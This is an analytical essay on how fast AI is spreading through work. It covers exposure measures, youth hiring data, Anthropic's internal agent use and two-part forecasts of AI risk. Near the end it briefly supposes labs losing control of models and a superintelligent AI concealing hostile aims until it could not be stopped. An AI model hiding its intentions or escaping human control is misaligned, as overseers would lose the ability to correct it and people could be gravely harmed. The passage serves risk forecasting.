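Computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% but an observed exposure of 33%. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Office and administrative work has a theoretical exposure of 90%, but data-entry keyers, among the ten most exposed occupations, have an observed exposure of 67%. Authorising repeat prescriptions has a theoretical exposure score of 1, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Three in ten workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero.

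The gap between 94% and 33% partly reflects how Anthropic calculates observed exposure. If people in computing used Claude for every feasible task but always worked alongside it, their observed exposure would be about 50%. The measure also misses work that people do with ChatGPT or other companies' tools.

Still, these figures roughly show the *diffusion gap*, the time between AI being able to do a given share of work and actually doing a stated share of it. The theoretical ratings describe language models as of early 2023. About three years later, people in computing, who adopt AI faster than almost anyone, were still far from using Claude for every task on the list. Some of those tasks needed software that nobody had built in 2023, so part of the delay came from building products.

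Employers' choices also affect how much people use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where employers did nothing to support chatbot use, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one but only 28% did so daily, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

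Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work. About 17% of users whose employers supported chatbots had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots, compared with 8% of other users. Some of these new tasks were reviewing what the AI had written or drafting rules for its use.

### Are there fewer jobs for young workers?

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI and compared employment changes in each group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

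Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. That left employment in the exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative fall, and a later one reported 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for firm-wide changes. The current version uses the simpler comparison above, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. The gap has therefore widened by about four points in a year, not the six points found by subtracting the first version's 13% from the current 19%.

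The details are mostly what we would expect if AI were the cause. Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young workers in those jobs were no more likely to leave or be dismissed than others. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rose where they mainly work with it. Base pay hardly changed.

But young people in exposed occupations might have struggled even without AI. The next table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that ADP has covered since 2018. Each row accounts for a different alternative explanation.

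| Adjustment | How far the most exposed occupations fell behind |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All of these together | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range.

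Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss brought them back to normal by late 2022, so the end of the boom doesn't explain the 17 points they lost afterwards.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's records than of the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same researchers, attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

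ADP's records also don't show which firms use AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard have this information for Denmark. They linked their survey to government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared how these had changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. The average differences were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

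They also found that employment of young Danes in occupations exposed to AI had fallen, much as in the United States. But it had fallen just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. If chatbots were replacing young workers, we would expect a larger fall at workplaces that encouraged their use.

This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, at least for Denmark up to the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because AI agents have since improved a great deal and the American gap has widened. Firms, including those that had not yet adopted AI, may also have hired fewer people because they expected it to do the work later.

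American studies of individual firms disagree about whether AI explains the fall in junior hiring. Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. It also cites Lambert and Schindler, who attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on payroll records and still found a link with AI.

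Other data also suggest that AI affects hiring more than total employment. Anthropic found that young Americans had become 14% less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation since ChatGPT's release, though the result was barely statistically significant. Researchers writing in ProMarket conclude from Swedish population registers and 4.6 million job advertisements that AI is changing whom firms hire but not reducing employment. They attribute the overall fall in job openings to monetary policy.

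Similar patterns in several countries make it fairly clear that young people have found it harder to get into exposed occupations. It is much less clear how much of this is due to AI. Insiders who predicted that AI would hit entry-level office jobs first may have been right about the direction. But Amodei forecast that half of those jobs would disappear within one to five years, and the 19% gap is well short of half even if AI explains all of it.

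### Why national figures have barely moved

In the ADP sample, total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs, and a little over half of those were in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall in young workers therefore amounts to roughly 0.9% of all jobs in the sample, or about a quarter of a percent a year. A shortfall of that size is easy to miss in national statistics, but it matters a lot to a graduate looking for a first programming job.

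Monthly figures are also noisy. In June 2026, employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, according to ADP Research. In July it was 3% lower, Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*, but that was the 34th month of decline in a row, so the smaller fall doesn't show a recovery. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) reports that employment is growing faster for workers aged 22 to 25 than for any other age group.

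Unemployment has not risen noticeably more for workers exposed to AI than for others. Anthropic compared the quarter of American workers with the highest observed exposure against those with none, and found no significant difference in how their unemployment rates had changed since late 2022. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a rise from 3% to 6% among exposed workers. But it would miss smaller effects, and it would miss young people who stay in education or stop looking for work because they can't find a first job.

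Productivity shows no sign of an AI boom either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 measures of whether AI is causing explosive economic growth. In May 2026 it saw no evidence in seven of them, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. Total factor productivity was growing at about the same rate as in recent years. One of the two strong signals was the rising share of income going to owners of capital, but that share was rising long before modern AI, so its rise is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The J-curve could also keep productivity growth ordinary while firms are still paying to retrain people and redesign their work.

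Layoffs that firms attribute to AI are a poor guide too. Executives choose what reason to give, and AI may sound better to investors than weak sales. Other firms may use AI to avoid hiring without announcing it, so even a perfect count of AI layoffs would miss reduced hiring, the change that the payroll data show most clearly. Across the ADP sample, both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022. For young people, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as elsewhere. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some evidence from Hyman and colleagues of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Managers' expectations don't help much either, since far fewer firms in McKinsey's surveys cut jobs because of AI than had expected to.

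Work can also change while the totals stay stable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but the finding fits the Danish evidence that jobs are changing while pay and hours aren't. According to RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum argues that people who look only at national employment and wages will miss a transformation that has already begun. He may be right, but if new tasks such as checking AI's output use up the time AI saves, work could change a great deal without people producing much more.

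A small effect on the whole economy could mean that AI is spreading slowly or that it is at the start of spreading fast. Suppose that AI raised total output by 0.5% in 2025 and 1% in 2026. Those figures fit both an effect that grows by half a point each year and one that doubles each year. In the first case, the effect would reach 3% in 2030, which would be hard to separate from everything else that affects growth. In the second, it would reach 16%, which would be obvious without a statistical model.

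## Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Whether AI's effect on output grows slowly or doubles every year depends partly on whether the delays that slowed electricity and computers also apply to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they mostly will. People who expect AI to spread faster reply that, unlike earlier technologies, it can help install itself. New benchmark records do little to settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that AI's abilities are improving very quickly.

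### The case for slow spread

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. They argue that each stage between a new method and its economic effect has its own speed limit. Developers who turn a model into a product learn much about how it fails from real customers, roads or patients, and where a failure could be dangerous, they can widen its use only gradually. Extra computing power doesn't make self-driving cars meet unusual situations any sooner. Once the product works, firms still have to rewrite jobs and rules around it.

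Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread to the riskiest uses last. One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, built to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported good accuracy, but when researchers at the University of Michigan checked the tool on their own hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who suspected an infection.

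Still, hospitals adopt some tools quickly. AI scribes reached thousands of doctors at one health organisation in just over a year, while software that reads scans still needs a radiologist to sign off. The pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore applies better to individual tasks than to whole industries.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had warmed to the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. In their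 view, many heads of AI companies take AI's potential seriously but ignore these bottlenecks.

Bottlenecks can also move. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) takes an example from their work in which AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and the useful question is whether regulators and companies can redesign the trials. Allowing for this makes the thesis more reasonable but harder to disprove, because its supporters can count any delay in its favour and explain any rapid change by pointing to an institution that reformed quickly. The thesis needs dated predictions as much as Amodei's forecasts do.

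### The case for fast spread

Most office workers already have a computer, an internet connection and software that can send text to an AI model. A factory owner switching to electricity in 1900 needed a supply of power, new motors and often a new building. AI avoids most of electricity's delay if the main cause was building wires and power stations, but much less of it if the main cause was reorganising factories, as David thought.

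One reply to David is that AI can install itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory floor. An AI agent can read the manual for a firm's old software, write code to connect it to newer software, move the data across and draft instructions for the staff. If two programs can't be connected, an agent may be able to operate them through the screen as a person would. Firms used to pay consultants and IT departments for much of this work. As models get better at the job itself, they also get better at installation, so the time between AI becoming capable of a task and firms using it for that task should shrink.

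In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected firms to struggle to fit chatbots into their work, but to find it easy to take on a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that uses the company's ordinary software and learns the job like a new employee. Many firms might then go from barely using AI to handing over whole jobs, with little in between. If he is right, firms' slow adoption of AI today is poor evidence of how quickly they will adopt it later.

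Some evidence suggests that the technical part of this already works. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) reported on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use its model, Claude. A former airport operations manager had used AI to build vehicle-tracking software, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience had built a program to monitor filtration. These examples come from 发现明日产品的's Chinese article about the study, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), which adds that some of these people learned from Claude that the programming language they were using was called Python.

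The same interviews show that AI had made the connecting software cheap to write, but someone still had to approve it, maintain it and take responsibility for it. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out the total cost. Elsewhere, enthusiasts sent their IT teams seven-page instructions written by AI, which colleagues then had to decipher.

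New firms could also speed up AI's spread by replacing old ones. A start-up has no old software or job descriptions to change, and one in Anthropic's study said it would need four times as many staff without AI. Electrification also went faster where owners were building new plants. But firms up to five years old employ only about a tenth of American private-sector workers, and they take a long time to displace large employers. Replacing old firms is harder still in regulated industries. For example, American regulators approved only a handful of new banks in most years after the 2008 financial crisis.

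In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This may be so, but it is no better an argument than the claim that insiders predict fast change because they own shares in AI companies.

### Comparing AI with the personal computer

The most cited comparison is by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who used their own surveys for generative AI and official American surveys for computers. The table also includes later figures for computer use at work and a recent estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that close to half of American workers use generative AI.

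| | Personal computer | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | IBM PC, August 1981 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Adults using it about three years later | 20% | 55% |
| Workers using it at work about three years later | 25% | 37% |
| Close to half of workers using it | 1993, after 12 years | 2026, after less than four years |

By this count, AI has spread about three times as fast at work as computers did. The computer figures include people who used terminals attached to older mainframes, so AI's lead in users is probably larger.

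Narayanan and Kapoor objected that comparing the spread of AI with that of the PC ignores differences in cost and in how many hours people use each technology. They thought it quite possible that AI was spreading more slowly than the PC had. The first IBM PC cost at least $1,565, or more than $5,000 in today's money, while anyone can try ChatGPT for free. People who used a computer at work in 1984 had an employer who had paid for it.

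A rough calculation can test their objection. Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025. The 1984 survey counted users, not hours. To match 5.7% of all hours, the quarter of workers who used a computer then would have had to spend about 23% of their time on it, or nine hours of a 40-hour week. Typists and data-entry clerks spent more than that, and many managers spent less. After three years, AI was well ahead of computers in users, but it may have been only about level in working time.

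Revenue is another measure of intensity, since heavy users usually pay more. IBM sold about $4 billion of personal computers in 1984, roughly $12 billion in 2025 prices, and OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. The two market leaders therefore had about the same revenue three years after launch, although the American economy nearly tripled in size between 1984 and 2025. AI companies' sales have grown quickly since, and a comparison of the fourth year would favour AI. These figures also leave out the leaders' many rivals in both industries.

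These comparisons support a modest version of the case for fast spread. People started using AI much sooner than they started using computers, which fits Comin and Hobijn's finding that newer technologies arrive faster. There is much less evidence that AI accounts for a larger share of the working day than computers did at the same stage.

### A company where use followed capability

Anthropic is the best-documented workplace where AI use closely followed capability. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and more than half thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to AI. A year later, according to Wilmers and colleagues, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

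PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) explains how the company calculated that ratio. The numerator is the total running time of every agent that employees direct themselves, plus any helper agents those agents launch, so one person running ten agents for an hour counts as ten agent hours. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, but shorter pauses may still count. The denominator is the number of staff multiplied by an assumed 40-hour week. In the research department alone, the ratio was 19 to 1.

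Accounts differ on when agents overtook people. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* gives March 2026, counting both agents that run on their own and agents that employees direct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, gives May, a date that may count only the agents that employees direct. By either account, the change took months.

An hour of an agent's work produces less than an hour of a person's. If the two produced the same amount, six agent hours for each staff hour would make Anthropic seven times as productive, but METR estimated in October that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

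PyTorchKR reports that engineers were committing 5.1 times as much code each to the shared codebase as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from other changes at a fast-growing company, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted engineers as adopters from the first month they ran at least five agent sessions, and adjusted for differences between individuals and between months. Adopters then produced much more code. Agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase.

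This is better evidence than a survey of how fast people feel, but engineers chose when to start using agents. Someone starting a project that needs a lot of new code has a good reason to adopt them that month, and would have written more code anyway. The report warns that "tool adoption is not random" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026), and that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or more business.

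Hiring changed most for junior technical staff, as PyTorchKR and Token Runner report:

| Share who were junior | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| All technical staff | 21% | 14% |

Teams that used Claude heavily began to question the need for junior staff in January 2026, and by April engineering and research teams were giving junior roles lower priority. In a company survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to hire fewer people, according to Token Runner. The junior share hardly changed in non-technical departments.

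Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so its number of junior staff probably rose even though their share fell. Suppose it grew from 1,000 people to 3,000. Technical staff fell from 61% of the total to 56%, so their number would have grown from 610 to 1,680, and the number of junior technical staff from about 130 to about 235. The dates of these figures don't match exactly, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to reverse that increase. A company that wasn't growing would have had to cut junior posts to produce the same change in shares.

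The people who remain spend more of their time supervising. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Managing agents, which includes writing their instructions and monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22% of work. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

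Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long it would take one person to read everything their agents write in a week:

- 12 hours in marketing and communications
- 26 hours in legal, policy and trust
- 43 hours in finance and accounting
- 424 hours in engineering and research

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers can't be reading most of what their agents write. Hochstein, a software engineer who studies how complex systems fail, notes that researchers have known since the 1980s that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it, and that the report doesn't address whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

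Outside researchers told the Guardian that they doubted Anthropic's motives and its framing, since the report came out shortly before the company was expected to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published totals and charts without the data behind them, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. But the report includes unflattering details, such as Anthropic's admission that none of its measures to protect its staff would help the junior people it no longer hires.

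### What carries over to a hospital, a bank or a small firm

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Interviews at its customers partially test this, because they include law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated their position. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. Anthropic shows the same pattern of reduced hiring and few dismissals. But *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) explains that every company in the study was a paying customer, and that the interviewers chose them to cover a wide range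 rather than to represent American business.

Hospitals lack the automatic checks that let Anthropic's engineers leave most of their agents' output unread. Someone who spends ten hours a week checking can read about 150,000 words, while an Anthropic engineer's agents write more than six million words a week. If a person had to read everything, only about 2% of that output would be usable. Much hospital work is also physical, so a hospital can adopt Anthropic's way of working in its billing office long before it can do so on its wards.

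A bank has more in common with Anthropic, because most of its staff work at computers and much of their work is checking documents against rules. One company in the study planned to hire over 90% fewer reviewers after it gave an agent this kind of job. But a bank has to show regulators why it refused a loan or missed a suspicious payment, so it may need to keep evidence about each decision, which would take up some of the hours it saves on reviewing. Agents may well shorten the delays caused by old computer systems.

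Small firms could adopt AI sooner than banks and still change less. Their owners can decide quickly, without persuading a committee. But a ten-person firm with one bookkeeper can't cut a third of its bookkeepers, so if AI saves a third of the bookkeeper's time, the firm gains only if it finds other work for that person to do.

Anthropic's staff also have a reason to spread what they learn, because many own shares in the company. In the customer interviews, by contrast, only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit helped employees directly, while 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. An executive at one company found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so they could walk their dogs. These workers had capable AI and used it heavily, but the company couldn't reorganise around time savings that were hidden from it. A better model wouldn't fix this, but an employer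 could by sharing the gains with staff.

Anthropic's experts disagree about how far the company's experience applies elsewhere. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, an economist there and one of the report's authors, had not yet seen a significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026). A month earlier Amodei had argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both can be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the future, but their statements show that working at an AI company doesn't commit someone to one view of how fast work is changing.

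### What to watch until the end of 2028

The two sides expect different things from the next two years, and some of the differences should be large enough to measure.

| Observation | Would favour slow spread | Would favour fast spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American working hours spent using AI | About 13% | 25% or more |
| Time an established bank or insurer takes to move a whole process to agents | Years | Months |
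| Spending on consultants and integration for each dollar spent on AI | Stays about the same | Falls sharply |
| AI acting without a professional's signature in medicine or lending | Still rare | Insurers and regulators routinely accept it |
| Reduced hiring because of AI | Mostly junior staff in exposed occupations | Experienced staff and less exposed firms too |

The figures in the first row extend estimates by Bick and colleagues that the share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points a year, it will reach about 13% at the end of 2028. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will reach about 25%. Two estimates aren't enough to establish a trend, so we could conclude little from a result between those figures.

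Time spent using AI will also become a less useful measure if agents need less supervision. A worker who hands a task to an agent and goes to a meeting spends almost no time "using AI", although AI is doing the work. Surveys would then need to measure the share of finished work AI produced as well as the time people spent using it.

If AI can install itself, firms should need fewer people to connect each new system, so spending on consultants is the most direct test of that claim. The claim is probably wrong, at least for the models of the next two years, if spending on integration keeps pace with spending on AI. Firms may keep paying consultants out of habit, so the time each project takes also matters.

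Reduced hiring is the easiest of these signs to misread, because a recession would also reduce hiring. Researchers would need to compare firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. If agents are now replacing junior staff outside AI companies, repeating that comparison with 2027 data should reveal a difference between the two groups that was absent in 2024.

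## How should forecasts of AI risk separate capability from use?

Two people can agree that firms take up AI slowly and still disagree about when AI will be able to do most office work. A single date for "AI takes over office work" hides whether a forecaster is unsure about the technology or about the firms. Writing the date as a sum keeps the two apart:

date when the work changes = date when the capability arrives + diffusion gap

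A forecaster then gives a range of probabilities for each part. Test results mostly help estimate the arrival date, while the history of electric motors and driverless taxis mostly helps estimate the gap.

### A worked example

The blogger Scott Alexander published forecasts in this form in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He dates the capability to when AI is "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". The diffusion gap is the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs. The other gaps in the table start from the same date.

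| Quantity | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap, until AI does half of them | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| Gap until AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| Gap until AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
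| Gap until people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

Alexander bases his ten-year median for the diffusion gap on the personal computer, which most jobs adopted about 20 years after it had become invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far, so he considered ten years a reasonable middle estimate. The gap could be much shorter if AI does its own installation. He attributes nearly all the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation, and thinks even Waymo's regulatory delay was only about five years. That estimate may be too high, since permits delayed Waymo's paid service in San Francisco by at most about 17 months. Alexander gives no 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

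If when the capability arrives is independent of how long it takes to spread, the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2037 is about 19%. The capability has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and then a 50% chance of spreading within ten years, which gives 12.5%. It has another 25% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2034 and then a 25% chance of spreading within three years, which adds 6.25%. The chance that the capability exists by the end of 2037 is much higher, at least 50%.

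The 19% is a lower bound because it leaves out some cases, such as AI that arrives in 2030 and spreads in five years. Linear interpolation between Alexander's figures gives about 23% for use and 57% for the capability. So a forecaster with these beliefs should expect capable AI by the end of 2037, but expect that it won't yet be doing half of knowledge work.

In Alexander's most likely single story, AI arrives in 2031 and does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, earlier than the 2044 date that comes from adding the two medians. Both can be right, because a long tail of late dates moves a median later without changing which story is most likely. But quoting only the story makes the forecast sound much bolder than it is.

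Some readers of Astral Codex Ten made the mistake that the two-part form should prevent. One took Alexander's 25% chance of arrival by 2027 to mean that knowledge-work employment should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered to bet against such a collapse at three to one. That collapse was a different and less likely event than the one Alexander had given 25%. Another reader multiplied the chance of arrival by 2027 (25%) by the chance of a gap under three years (25%), and got one in 16 for AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030.

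A bet on employment also depends on a third quantity, how many jobs disappear once AI does a given share of the work. One reader thought that if AI did half of knowledge work, half the jobs would have to disappear. Another replied that if output grew tenfold, the 10% left to people would equal all the work done before. If we assumed a 50% chance of heavy job losses once AI does half of knowledge work, the 19% forecast for the end of 2037 would fall to about 9%.

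### When the two parts are linked

The 19% is based on the assumption that the arrival date and the gap are independent, which they may not be. AI might arrive early because it speeds up its own development, and the same AI would soon be very good at connecting itself to a firm's old software. A shortage of chips could delay both arrival and spread, since developers need chips to train a better model and customers need them to run it. In both cases early arrival goes with fast spread, which raises the chance of change by 2037 above 19%.

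Very capable AI could also spread more slowly if it arrived early. In 2027, few firms would have their data in order and few regulators would have written rules for it. By 2034, firms would have spent years adapting to weaker models, so they would have less left to do.

The next table shows how much this matters. The percentages in the second and third rows are invented, but each set is consistent with Alexander's overall figures.

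| Assumption | Chance of a gap under 10 years if AI arrives by 2027 | Chance of a gap under 3 years if AI arrives in 2028–2034 | Lower bound for AI doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two parts are independent | 50% | 25% | 19% |
| Early arrival goes with fast spread | 80% | 30% | 28% |
| Early arrival goes with slow spread | 30% | 20% | 13% |

If the earliest arrivals always came with the shortest gaps, the straight-line method would give about 38%, well below the 57% for the capability. Self-improvement seems to be the strongest of these links, because it is also the main reason to expect a very early arrival. That makes 19% more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody has data on how the arrival date and the gap are related, though, so forecasters should say what gap they expect after an early arrival and after a late one.

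### Which risks need wide use?

People often forecast "AI risk" with one number, but some dangers require millions of people and firms to use AI, while others could develop inside one company.

| Risk | What has to happen first | What slow adoption by firms would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research faster than anyone can make it safe | The capability arrives and a lab uses it internally | Very little |
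| A lab loses control of a model | The same | Very little |
| Criminals or governments use AI to build weapons or attack computers | The capability arrives and they get access to it | Little, if they can still get the model |
| Mass job loss | Employers across the economy use AI and cut staff | Delay it |
| People gradually lose influence over companies and governments | Institutions hand many decisions to AI | Delay it |

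The first two need almost no diffusion, because a lab is the first to use its own models. It doesn't have to persuade a client or connect the model to another company's old systems, and it can start using the model before the public knows it exists. We can't learn anything about this internal use from data on how many accountants use AI.

Misuse requires access to a model but not wide use of it. One group could use a model to design a dangerous virus even if most hospitals and law firms have never opened it. The risk depends on whether the developer releases the model, how well its filters work, and whether someone steals or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Alexander expects companies to train their own models heavily against helping with bioweapons, and governments to ban openly available models after a first disaster. If so, misuse might depend mainly on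 what happens between release and the ban.

Mass job loss requires the whole sequence from capability to widespread use. So does gradual loss of influence, in which managers and officials hand over decisions one at a time until they can't realistically take them back, without any AI having to seize power. The kinds of obstacles that slowed the adoption of electric motors protect people from both risks, at least for a while.

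Alexander thinks an AI could eliminate humanity only if it were superhuman and widely used, or if it were far more powerful still and used to some smaller, unknown degree. An extremely persuasive AI could gain that ability sooner. So slow diffusion may delay this danger, but it can't be relied on to prevent it.

### Why slow change at work is weak evidence of safety

Alexander's median estimates are that AI will take four years to go from human level to beating top geniuses, and that human-level AI will take ten years to spread. Alexander therefore expects superhuman AI to exist, in most cases, before human-level AI has finished spreading. The reasoning behind the four-year estimate is that AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, only a few years passed between programs first beating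 professionals and beating everyone. The main argument for a longer gap is that developers have plenty of human work to train models on, but no examples of work beyond the best humans.

A shorter median isn't quite enough to show that superhuman AI usually comes first. If the two gaps are independent, linear interpolation of the missing figures gives a 59% to 72% chance that it does. Alexander's numbers therefore support "in most cases", but not by a huge margin. Superhuman AI would probably speed up the rest of the diffusion, but that would not change which came first.

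Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work arrived three years ago or that it hasn't arrived. They notice that AI still does less than half of that work. On Alexander's figures, they would see this 75% of the time if the AI had arrived, and always if it hadn't, so their estimate of the chance that it has arrived should fall only from 50% to 43% (0.75/1.75). Ordinary unemployment figures are therefore weak evidence that powerful AI is still far off, and testing the models would tell us far more.

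Slow use of AI could even remove some warnings of its dangers. Alexander gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the attacks of September 2001 did before they lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. One argument against expecting such a "warning shot" is that people will probably give AI control of dangerous systems gradually. A lab might then reach superintelligence before any AI was in a position to cause a visible disaster, and a superintelligent AI that wanted to do harm might know to wait.

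A good counterargument is that technology usually advances because many people work with the current version and learn from it. If each new generation needs more than a year to spread, even a very intelligent AI can't fit a century of inventions into one year. Alexander accepts that slow diffusion could limit superintelligence this way. The argument applies best to inventions that people have to build and try out, and less well to software that a lab can test on its own computers.

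### A forecast based on research at one lab

The most prominent recent forecast of AI risk is about capability alone. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group later pushed its forecast dates back, then on 10 November 2026 moved them much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

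Their largest single reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

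They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Restrict the group's full model to runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

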